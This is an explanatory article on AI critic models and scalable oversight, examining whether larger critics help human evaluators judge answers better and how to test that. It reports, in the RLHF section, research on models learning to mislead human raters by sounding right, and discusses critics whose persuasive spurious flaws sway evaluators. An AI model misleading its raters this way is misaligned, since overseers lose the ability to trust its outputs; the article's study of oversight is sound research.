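# Model scale and the usefulness of AI critics to human evaluators

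## What critic models do and why scale might matter

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, a statement of one or more flaws in the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, the answer model. A person, the evaluator, reads the critique and must decide how good the answer is. Researchers at OpenAI trained critics for summaries in 2022 and for computer code in 2024, hoping to help people supervise AI systems whose work has become hard to check unaided. Larger language models do better than small ones at most tasks, so a larger critic might help the evaluator more, but only if several separate conditions are met.

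Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find fault with short summaries of longer texts. One summary was supposed to describe the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan, the Prosecutor's Office and the Ministry of Internal Affairs. The contractor who wrote it deliberately included a mistake, claiming that the ministry prevents offenses by judges. The text gave the ministry no authority over judges. An evaluator working alone complained that the summary left out some duties of each body but missed the mistake about the judges. Another evaluator, who could see the critic's suggestions, adopted one which denied that the ministry was responsible for preventing offenses by "the judges and ministry staff." That critique was partly wrong, since an honest summary of the same text does include preventing offenses by ministry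 staff among the ministry's duties, but it showed the evaluator the planted mistake. Both evaluators graded the summary 5 out of 7.

A critic begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers call this stage pre-training. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the job they want done. Saunders and colleagues used critiques that their contractors had written, and the model learned to imitate them. Model scale is the size of the base model, usually measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or by the computation used in pre-training. Saunders and colleagues could not compare their five base models directly on size, partly because the models had learned from different data, so they ranked them by prediction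 error after fine-tuning.

### Training on human ratings

Fine-tuning on examples can only teach a model what people are able to demonstrate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead rate or compare a model's answers, which is usually quicker than writing an ideal one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the answer model over many rounds toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The judges' mistakes also carry over into training, which is why McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call human ability to evaluate a fundamental limit on RLHF.

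*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, which only approximates approval, and raters approve of incorrect answers when they overlook the flaws. Occasional carelessness does limited harm because it averages out with enough data, but systematic mistakes are worse. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of error when the prose around it is confident, training rewards answers that present that kind of error in confident prose.

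It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues trained two small models with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after training. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 18 on programs, while the answers became hardly more correct. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious faults in the setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The stories had been cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model was not given the story at all. A model trained this way can learn little except how to sound right. When they repaired one of the three experiments and moved it to a newer base model, training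 raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the effect vanished. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. The original study's numbers are therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem, though the mechanism still holds.

McAleese and colleagues' critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of helping people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check alone.

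### From a larger critic to a better verdict

For a critique to improve a rating, the critic has to find a flaw and describe it. The evaluator then has to check the criticism, judge correctly whether it is right, and rate the whole answer more accurately as a result. Scale could affect each of these steps, and there is no reason to expect it to affect them equally.

Scale most obviously affects how well a critic finds flaws. A larger model has generally learned more facts and more code. McAleese and colleagues attribute part of their human reviewers' poor performance at finding bugs to a lack of knowledge about particular programming libraries, and a larger critic might fill such gaps.

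Explaining what is wrong with an answer is a separate ability from detecting that it is flawed. Saunders and colleagues give the example that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but may struggle to explain why a certain cat photo is not a dog. Similarly, a model might detect that an answer is bad without being able to show anyone why. A model that only reports whether an answer is flawed is called a discriminator. Even when it is accurate, it doesn't give the evaluator a specific flaw to check.

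A person has to check the critiques, and that person's abilities do not grow with the model. A larger critic may write more specific critiques that are quicker to confirm. It may also give a more plausible account of a spurious flaw (one that is not there), or describe a real flaw in terms the evaluator cannot follow. Even when a critique is correct and the evaluator believes it, the verdict may not change. The critique may be a nitpick, a real but trivial complaint, or the evaluator may have already marked the answer down for other reasons, which plausibly explains the two identical grades in the Azerbaijan case.

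Because these steps come one after another, a weak step limits the benefit of improving the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small critic finds and states half of the serious flaws that evaluators overlook, a large critic finds and states 80%, and evaluators accept a correct critique 60% of the time. The large critic then raises the share of overlooked flaws that get caught from 30% to 48%. Even a larger critic could not raise that share above 60% unless its critiques were also easier for people to confirm. Spurious flaws reduce the gain, because each one an evaluator believes changes a correct verdict on a sound answer to an incorrect one. The measure that matters is uplift, the evaluator's accuracy with critiques minus the accuracy without them. Critique quality, meaning how good the critique is in itself, is easier to measure but can improve while uplift stays flat.

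Scale also changes the answers that critics review. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes become more subtle as the model becomes more accurate. Saunders and colleagues' evaluators found flaws less often in summaries from larger models, which could mean that the summaries had fewer flaws, less noticeable ones, or both. A larger critic should find more of the flaws in a fixed set of answers. But in self-critique, where a model criticizes its own answers or those of a model of the same size, the critic improves with scale while the flaws become harder to find, and general reasoning cannot determine which change is faster.

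### Why a stated flaw is easier to check

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model can find flaws in an answer it wrote itself because recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. The case for showing critiques to people rests on a related idea, that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than discovering it.

OpenAI illustrated its code critic, CriticGPT, with a short Python function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir. The function worked out the requested file's full path and checked whether it began with "/safedir". A tired reviewer would probably approve this code, but the critique pointed out that an attacker could get past the check with a similarly named folder. A reviewer who has read that can try a path such as /safedir2/secrets, see it pass, and confirm the bug within a minute. Without the critique, the reviewer has to think of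 that path while considering everything else that might be wrong with the function.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made an earlier, more general form of this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. They noted exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as working it out, though asking for an explanation along with the answer usually makes evaluation the easier task again. For critiques to be useful, they must likewise be easier to judge than the answers they are about.

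A critique is sometimes no easier to judge than the answer it criticizes. Saunders and colleagues give an example against their own method. A critique of a proposal for dealing with climate change may concern its economic effects, and the evaluator may need a forecast of how the climate will change to judge it, which is no easier than the original question. OpenAI adds that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, with no single place to point to.

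The critic may not need to be large. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak supervisor can give useful criticism without being able to solve or judge the whole task, as long as the criticism does not mislead. But the critiques in that work go to a stronger model, which combines them with its own knowledge. A person checking an answer on an unfamiliar subject has less knowledge to combine with them.

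### The complexity analogy

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues support the argument with an analogy to computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. One NP problem is to choose values for true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition in a long list. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every list, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions. A critic can shorten the check by pointing to a condition that the solution fails. In one of the study's examples, the answer makes *g* true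 and *f* and *a* false, and the critique names the condition "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*", so the evaluator needs to look at only three values.

The analogy itself comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who treat the human as a polynomial-time computer and the model as a computer without limits, and ask which problems the two could solve between them. If the model learns by imitating demonstrations, people must be able to solve the problem themselves, which corresponds to P. If people only evaluate answers, as in RLHF, the model can do the searching and the reach extends to NP. (Saunders and colleagues add its mirror image, co-NP.)

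Judging an answer through critiques goes one level higher. Write $H(q,x,y)=1$ when the evaluator, looking at question $q$, answer $x$ and critique $y$, still accepts the answer. Training then aims for an answer that survives every possible critique:

$$\exists x\ \forall y\quad H(q,x,y)=1$$

The problem is to decide whether there is an answer $x$ such that, for every critique $y$, the evaluator finds that $y$ fails. Problems of this form make up the level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. The evaluator only has to recognize a valid critique when shown one, not come up with critiques or check them all. Adding a critic of critiques moves the problem up one more level.

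Both parties in this picture are idealized. The evaluator is a fixed procedure that gets every sufficiently small check right and is never tired or swayed by a confident tone. The critic finds a fatal critique whenever one exists, which the "for all" in the formula requires. An evaluator can take the critic's silence as evidence that an answer is sound only if the critic is this reliable. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only".

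The analogy also doesn't predict anything about a critic of a particular size, because it assumes a model with unlimited computing power. It describes which kinds of problem people could supervise in principle, but not at what scale a critic starts to be useful or whether its usefulness rises steadily from there. Later theory shows that how strong the honest side needs to be depends partly on the rules of the debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original scheme assumed an honest side able to simulate an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

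### Debate and recursive reward modeling

Irving and colleagues had already considered a system that would both answer questions and point out flaws in answers. They recognized that its criticisms could also be flawed, so they proposed debate. Two models argue for competing answers in short turns, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only the passport objection would have rejected Bali, even though the objection had a good answer. A single critique stops at about that stage, and McAleese and colleagues accept that it may be substantially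 weaker than a multi-step procedure.

In recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed later the same year, a person trains an AI agent on tasks simple enough to judge alone, uses that agent as an assistant when judging the next agent on harder tasks, and repeats the process. A critic is one such assistant. In the simplest form of debate, the human decides only whether the critique is valid, and that decision determines whether the answer is accepted. In recursive reward modeling, the human still judges the answer directly and may consult several critiques or ignore them all. Experiments with critics mostly follow this second pattern. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presents such experiments as a continuation of the work on both proposals.

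It is unclear how much any of this is used in practice. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its process for collecting human ratings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate against recursive reward modeling for agents in real use.

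## How to test whether a larger critic helps people more

The two OpenAI teams, Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues, each trained critics of several sizes and measured how much a critic helped people, but neither measured how that help changed with size. Both teams gave evaluators help from only the strongest critic, and used the smaller critics only to produce critiques for people to rate. Repeating the human experiment with a smaller critic would not be enough to fill this gap, because the result depends on which answers the critics review, how many of those answers are flawed, and what the experimenter counts as help.

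### Whose size to vary

The simplest design keeps the answers fixed and changes only the critic. McAleese and colleagues had critics of different sizes review the same kind of code with planted bugs, and contractors recorded whether each critique mentioned the bug. Since every critic faces the same flaws, any difference in results comes from the critics. But a developer with a larger critic usually also has a larger answer model, whose mistakes are subtler, so a test on fixed answers will tend to overstate what the developer gains.

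An experimenter can instead keep one critic and change the answer model to measure how quickly flaws become harder to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, did this with verifiers, models that reason about an answer and then judge it correct or incorrect. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. A strong model gets the easy problems right, so its wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, and those might be harder to check whoever wrote them. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared only problems that every answer model had got wrong at least once. Their figures still can't show whether a larger verifier would have rejected the stronger model's wrong answers as often as the weak model's.

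Self-critique, where the answering model and the critic grow together, is close to how a developer would use a critic built from the latest model, but it shows only the net result of the two changes. Suppose self-critiques name a real flaw in half of all flawed answers at every model size. Scale might have had no effect on the critic or the answers, or it might have made the critic much better at finding flaws while making the flaws harder to find by the same amount. The net result alone is not enough to predict how a large critic would do on a small model's answers. Larger models also write fewer flawed answers, so the share of all answers that receive a valid critique can fall because there is less to criticize. Saunders and colleagues therefore reported their self-critique results both for all answers and for only those in which people had found a flaw.

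Testing every size of critic on answers from every size of answer model avoids these ambiguities. In the resulting grid, only the critic changes down each column, only the answer model changes along each row, and each model critiques its own answers on the diagonal. The grid also shows whether a large critic's advantage grows or shrinks as the answers improve. Zhou and colleagues paired 15 verifiers with 15 answer models. In a further comparison, they found that GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier shrank as the answer models got stronger. Saunders and colleagues made a smaller grid in which people rated how helpful each critique was. Neither grid shows whether reading the output helped people judge the answers more accurately.

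### Critique quality and uplift

Rating critiques takes little work, because one person can compare several at once. Measuring how much a critic improves evaluators' verdicts takes more, since it requires a control group who judge the same answers without a critic. Ratings alone may not be enough, as experiments on other kinds of AI help give reason to doubt that better critiques reliably produce better verdicts.

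The closest precedent is an economics experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to no model. Experts graded the work out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, the work that models produced alone improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without one. Grading only the models' own output would have predicted steady gains in people's finished work that did not occur.

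This result may not apply to critics. Merali's participants were writing documents, not judging them, and they earned their full bonus at a grade of 5, so they had little reason to aim higher. With about 500 people divided among 13 models and a control group, a modest upward slope could also have gone undetected. An earlier trial with 300 professional translators, reported in Merali (2024), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that a tenfold increase in compute did raise the grades of assisted work, by 0.18 standard deviations. Since a model's improvement doesn't always carry through to the work of the people using it, an experimenter has to measure whether it does.

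### A worked example

A simple model shows how a better critic can make verdicts worse. In the model, evaluators without a critic catch 27% of flaws, the rate at which Saunders and colleagues' unaided evaluators found flaws that a writer had deliberately hidden. The other numbers are invented.

An evaluator accepts or rejects each answer. When an answer is flawed, the evaluator may notice the flaw alone, with probability $h$. Otherwise the critic may report it, with probability $r$, and the evaluator may accept the report, with probability $a$. The flaw escapes only if both routes fail:

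$$P(\text{catch a flaw}) = 1-(1-h)(1-ra)$$

When an answer is sound, the evaluator may still reject it unprompted, with probability $u$. The critic may also report a spurious flaw, with probability $s$, which the evaluator believes with probability $b$. The answer passes if neither happens:

$$P(\text{pass a sound answer}) = (1-u)(1-sb)$$

Let $h=0.27$, $u=0.1$, $a=0.8$ and $s=0.4$. Suppose the small critic detects 30% of flaws ($r=0.3$), and evaluators believe 20% of the spurious flaws it reports ($b=0.2$). The large critic detects 70% of flaws ($r=0.7$), but evaluators believe 40% of the spurious flaws it reports ($b=0.4$) because it argues better.

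| | Flaws caught | Sound answers passed | Accuracy if half the answers are flawed | Accuracy if 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 27.0% | 90.0% | 58.5% | 86.9% |
| Small critic | 44.5% | 82.8% | 63.7% | 80.9% |
| Large critic | 67.9% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 75.2% |

When half the answers are flawed, the large critic gives the best verdicts. When only 5% are flawed, the order reverses, because a critic can then raise false alarms on 95 of every 100 answers. With these figures, the large critic is better than no critic only if more than about 26% of the answers are flawed. An experiment in which half the answers are flawed could therefore show a large benefit from a critic that would do harm in ordinary use.

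The outcome depends heavily on $b$. If the large critic's spurious flaws were no more convincing than the small one's, accuracy with the large critic at 5% flawed would be 82.1%, higher than with the small critic but still below the unaided figure. Doubling $b$ may be too pessimistic. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) measured how far messages from models of different sizes shifted people's views. It found that persuasiveness rose with size but with sharply diminishing returns, so that the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as big. But a political message is not a claim about a bug, so the same curve may not apply. The calculation also treats the evaluator's and the critic's chances of noticing a flaw as independent. If both tend to miss the same flaws, the critic adds less than the table suggests.

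Accuracy alone is a poor summary when flaws are rare. An evaluator who approved everything would score 95% in the last column, ahead of all three rows, without catching a single flaw. Experimenters should report the catch rate and the pass rate separately, so that developers can weight them by how common flawed answers are in practice and how serious it is to miss one.

The same arithmetic appears in real data on automated code review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed short programs and were asked for either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. Asking for the explanation and fix raised the share of correct programs the models rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%, but they caught nearly every buggy program either way. In 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, that means about two more false alarms and almost no extra bugs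 caught. The verdicts get slightly worse, but the developer also receives about nine fixes that pass the tests. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how many of the false alarms a programmer would have believed.

An experiment with people can estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI assistant, and split the results by whether the assistant was right. People rely on the assistant too little if they are still wrong when it is right, and too much if they are wrong more often than unaided people when it is wrong. An experimenter who reports only the average across both cases can mistake a critic that helps and misleads evaluators equally for one that they ignore.

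### Establishing which answers are flawed

All of these measurements require someone to know the truth about each answer, but critics are meant for cases where that is hard to establish. One solution is to plant the flaws, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did by inserting bugs into code. The contractor knows what the bug is, so it is easy to check whether a critique identifies it. But the mistakes people insert may not be the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than bugs raters had caught in ordinary work. That comparison is skewed, because the ordinary set includes only bugs that a person had already noticed.

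*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) raises a stronger objection, that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors that the model it checks tends to make. The test should therefore use that model's natural errors. This matters particularly for self-critique, where the critic and the answer model have learned from the same data and may share blind spots that a person inserting errors deliberately would not think to exploit.

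A fair comparison of critic sizes should not use one of the competing critics to select difficult flaws. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five sets of solutions with expert-checked errors. For the programming set, they kept only buggy programs that an early version of GPT-4 had failed to recognize as flawed. This makes the test demanding, but it puts that version of GPT-4 at a disadvantage against every other critic.

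Writers can also compose entire answers that are deliberately misleading and record the flaw hidden in each. Saunders and colleagues used summaries written this way to check that their critic was exposing real problems and not just persuading evaluators to complain. Evaluators found 27% of the hidden flaws without the critic's help and 45% with it. Such answers are a reasonable stand-in for the output of a model that is trying to deceive, but a less good one for the output of a model that is merely mistaken.

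#### Sandwiching

Another approach is to choose evaluators who know less than the available experts. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between those of ordinary participants and specialists. In Cotra's example, people without medical training would try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or medical literature, and clinicians would judge how well they had done only at the end. The participants work with a model more capable than they are, as everyone may one day do, but experts can still catch their mistakes. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-experts achieve with the method and what experts achieve.

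*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment, in a simplified form. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model. The questions had known answers, so the experiment didn't need experts. On specialized exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the model at best 66%, and people with the model 75%. On questions about long stories, with five minutes allowed for each, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90% on the exam questions and 93.5% on the story questions.

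The design works only if the participants lack something the model can supply. Bowman and colleagues dropped two of their ten participants, one from each task, who had outscored the model without help, at 84% and 89%. They acknowledged that removing strong performers makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help doesn't improve performance. To adapt the design to critics, an experimenter would have non-experts judge complete answers alongside critiques, and have experts separately determine which answers are flawed and why.

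Experts are expensive, and they disagree. For the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the internet. On 97 of 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the official key, so Recchia and colleagues marked those questions as unreliable and left them out of their evaluations. Excluding them is the safe choice, but it may remove some of the hardest cases, where a better critic would have mattered most.

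#### Exact checkers

Saunders and colleagues wrote programs that could check both the answers and the critiques for tasks such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words. These programs remove the need for human labels, but they limit the experiment to tasks that a person with a computer could check without a critic.

For more realistic programs, the usual checker is a set of tests, which can be wrong. Farrag, repeating an earlier study of code review, found that the released test files for one of its benchmarks defined their checks but never ran them. When asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs under the original labels but 5.9% under audited and corrected labels, so many of the apparent false alarms came from labeling errors. Such errors penalize the best critics most, because those critics are most likely to find real bugs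 that the tests missed.

Even when the label for the whole answer is correct, an evaluator can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason, and most experiments would count that as a success. Recchia and colleagues argue in *FindTheFlaws* that such success may not carry over to harder problems, and that experimenters should check whether the evaluator identified the real error.

### What else can differ between a small and a large critic

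Training is the most obvious confound. Saunders and colleagues' base models differed in their pre-training data. Most of the critiques in the training set were also of answers from relatively capable models, which may have prepared the critics better for some answers than for others, though the researchers thought this effect was minimal. A cleaner comparison would use one family of models with the same mix of pre-training data and the same critique training.

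Critics also differ in how much they write. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that make more claims are more likely to include the bug, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. If the larger critic helps more only because it lists more problems, a small critic told to list more might help as much. Length can also distort the scores when a language model rates critiques in place of the evaluator. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that criticize answers about images, the language model judge tended to give longer critiques higher scores, and a 32-billion-parameter model outscored a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family.

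A more basic problem with model judges is that they disagree with one another. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked four of them to choose the more useful of two critiques of a photograph, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4o chose the critiques from two small models in 73 to 81% of pairs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 chose them in 9 to 12%. An experimenter who used only one judge could have concluded either that small critics are more useful than people or that they are less useful. Photographs are an unfavorable case for model judges, because taste is more subjective than the presence of a bug, but the disagreement is still a good reason to keep people in the experiment.

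A smaller critic can make up for its size by using more computation when it runs, either by reasoning at length before it writes or by producing many critiques and keeping the best. The full version of CriticGPT searched over 28 samples for each answer, but McAleese and colleagues left the search out when they compared model sizes. A fair comparison could give each critic either the same number of attempts or the same amount of computation. Matching the amount of computation is closer to the choice a developer faces.

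In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Because evaluators have knowledge of their own, part of the overall gain could come from people answering when they know the answer and otherwise copying the model. This strategy would beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating the model's answers, and its advantage would disappear as models came to know whatever their users know.

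Evaluators also improve with practice. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' experiments, people checking facts without help went from 75.1% to 82.7% correct, and the form of assistance that had worked best no longer made a significant difference. If an experimenter tested the small critic first and the large one months later with the same people, the large critic might look useless only because the people had improved. The way help is presented matters too. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting an assistant's help against no assistance, and on the harder examples only one, search results with quoted evidence, significantly raised accuracy.

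Many experiments also omit a basic comparison, with an evaluator who just adopts the model's verdict. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to a model, but the model alone scored 75%. For a critic, the matching baseline is its own verdict on whether the answer has a serious flaw. This baseline rises as critics grow, so uplift over unaided people can keep increasing even while assisted people are less accurate than the critic alone. Copying the model's verdict doesn't solve oversight, because it assumes the model is trustworthy, which is what the evaluator is supposed to check. But if evaluators do worse than the critic alone, something is going wrong between the critique and their verdict.

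### How many judgments it takes

To compare two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two separate groups, an experimenter needs roughly this many independent judgments in each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting an increase from 27% to 45% of flaws found, the improvement Saunders and colleagues saw when they added their best critic, takes about 108 judgments per group. If that critic's successor raised the rate from 45% to 50%, detecting the improvement would take about 1,560 per group, over fourteen times as many. Showing that critics help therefore takes far fewer judgments than showing that a larger critic helps more, which may be part of why the OpenAI teams tested only their strongest critics on people.

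A study usually needs a larger sample than this because judgments are rarely independent. If each evaluator judges ten answers, and one person's judgments correlate at 0.05, the required sample size rises by 45%. Repeated material also makes judgments less independent. Farrag found that 533 pairs of programs in one benchmark covered only 91 distinct tasks.

Published studies give a sense of how many participants such a test might need. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people and gave them four questions each, to have an 85% chance of detecting a small difference between assisted people and the model alone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) required 1,050 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a slightly larger effect. Neither study compared a range of model sizes.

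### A decisive experiment

A convincing test would collect human evaluators' verdicts for every combination of critic size and answer-model size. It could use four critics from one model family, spanning at least a thousandfold range of pre-training compute and trained on the same critiques. The answers, some sound and some with naturally occurring errors, would come from three models of different sizes. Experts who never saw the critiques would mark every serious flaw and resolve their disagreements before the evaluators began.

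The evaluators should understand the task but lack the experts' knowledge. Each would be randomly assigned to one critic, or to none, for the whole session, so that any trust they developed would be in that critic alone. All groups would work over the same period and see answers from all three answer models without knowing which model wrote each answer. All critiques would have the same layout and the same maximum number of claims. Evaluators would accept or reject each answer and give their reason, and the experts would check the reason against the known flaws. Each critic would also record its own verdict on each answer, as a baseline for measuring how much evaluators defer to it.

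The main result would be the change in uplift for every tenfold increase in the critic's compute, with catches and false alarms reported separately. Before starting, the experimenters should publish their analysis plan and the smallest change they would consider worthwhile, as Farrag did with a margin of five percentage points. The analysis should account for differences in evaluators' skill and answers' difficulty. Rating the same critiques for quality would show whether quality and uplift change together. If quality rose with size while uplift stayed level, the limit would be the evaluators or how they received the critiques. If uplift rose on fixed answers but fell along the diagonal, critics would be improving more slowly than flaws were becoming harder to expose.

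Five groups judging 1,560 flawed answers each would make 7,800 judgments. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 10% to 15% would take about 680 sound answers per group, or 3,400 more judgments. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent a median of fifty minutes reviewing a piece of code. At that rate, all the judgments would take over 9,000 hours; at five minutes each, they would take about 930. These totals assume independent judgments and cover only the average effect of critic size. Detecting a five-point difference in that effect between weak and strong answer models would take about four times as many judgments.

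Such an experiment would still measure only people's verdicts. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal evaluation would also train answer models on ratings made with and without a critic's help, then compare the code those models write. They judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

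## Summaries: critiques from models of five sizes

Saunders and colleagues chose topic-based summarization, in which a summary covers one aspect of a text instead of the whole. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. One story was about a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself, and the question was about its setting. A model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the setting is a video game, since the king is Steve from Minecraft. The revised summary put the kingdom in Minecraft.

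Each model learned all of these tasks. Its training examples included about 6,200 summaries, 15,300 critiques, 14,300 revisions and 41,700 judgments of whether a critique was helpful, meaning that it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. The researchers collected these examples in rounds. They first trained a model to summarize, then gathered contractors' critiques of its summaries, retrained it on both tasks, and finally had contractors judge the critiques it wrote.

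The same model both answers and criticizes, so it has the same knowledge in both roles. Saunders and colleagues expected that the model could criticize any mistake it could recognize when answering. They could still mix model sizes by having a model of one size criticize summaries from a model of another.

The researchers ranked their five base models by loss, the prediction error on held-out examples of the contractors' work, and counted a lower loss as a larger scale. Where two models were directly comparable, the one with more parameters usually had the lower loss. But a trend plotted against loss doesn't show a developer how much improvement to expect from ten times more computing power. The contractors' work also included critiques, so a model could rank as larger partly because it was better at predicting what human critics write. Some of the link between scale and critique quality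 may therefore come from the measure itself, though probably not most of it, because loss closely followed parameter count.

### What the best critic did for evaluators

To test whether critiques help people, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list every flaw they could find in a summary, reading only as much of the source text as they needed. They chose texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those used in training, so that help would make more of a difference.

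Each question had three summaries. The best model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. Evaluators judged each summary either alone or with critiques, which made six conditions. Each question had six evaluators, one per condition, and none of them had seen the text before.

For the assisted evaluators, the model wrote eight critiques, some with more random wording than others. The researchers removed duplicates and ordered the rest by a helpfulness score, the model's estimate of the chance that a person would find the critique helpful. Evaluators saw the scores and could copy a critique into their own list with one click, then edit it.

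Evaluators who saw AI critiques listed about 50% more flaws than unaided evaluators. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for the unaided group, and gave an average grade of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They took slightly longer, but only because they had more flaws to write up.

Most of the flaws on the assisted lists came from the critic, and evaluators edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unaided evaluators had found flaws. Their lists were only about 50% longer than the unaided lists, so they must have written roughly half as many criticisms of their own as unaided evaluators did, which means the critic replaced some of their searching as well as lengthening their lists.

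Minor flaws accounted for the largest part of the increase, and most of the model's critiques were about omissions from the summary. Evaluators also found more inaccuracies and more flaws they considered major or critical.

Saunders and colleagues published examples that show why a lower grade is hard to interpret. In one, an honest summary of a story about a man's death described his coworker looking for him at "the court." An unaided evaluator gave it 7 out of 7. An assisted evaluator adopted the critic's correction, that the two men worked at a golf course, and gave it 5. In another, the best model summarized the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The unaided evaluator again gave 7 and the assisted evaluator 5, because the summary did not mention that the Treasury is the island government's finance department. "The court" was a real mistake, but the Treasury complaint was at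 best a nitpick, since the question was about what the department does.

An earlier test in the same project varied how many critiques people saw:

| Critiques shown | Flaws found per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 flaws per summary and the next four added 0.25, so the benefit had not leveled off at eight. Showing evaluators more critiques from the same critic is evidently an easy way to lengthen their lists of flaws.

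In the main experiment, evaluators received help only from the best of the five models, and the earlier test varied only the number of critiques.

### Planted flaws

The summaries with hidden flaws showed whether the longer lists contained real problems. The contractor who had hidden each flaw later judged whether the other evaluators had found it and whether each of their criticisms was valid.

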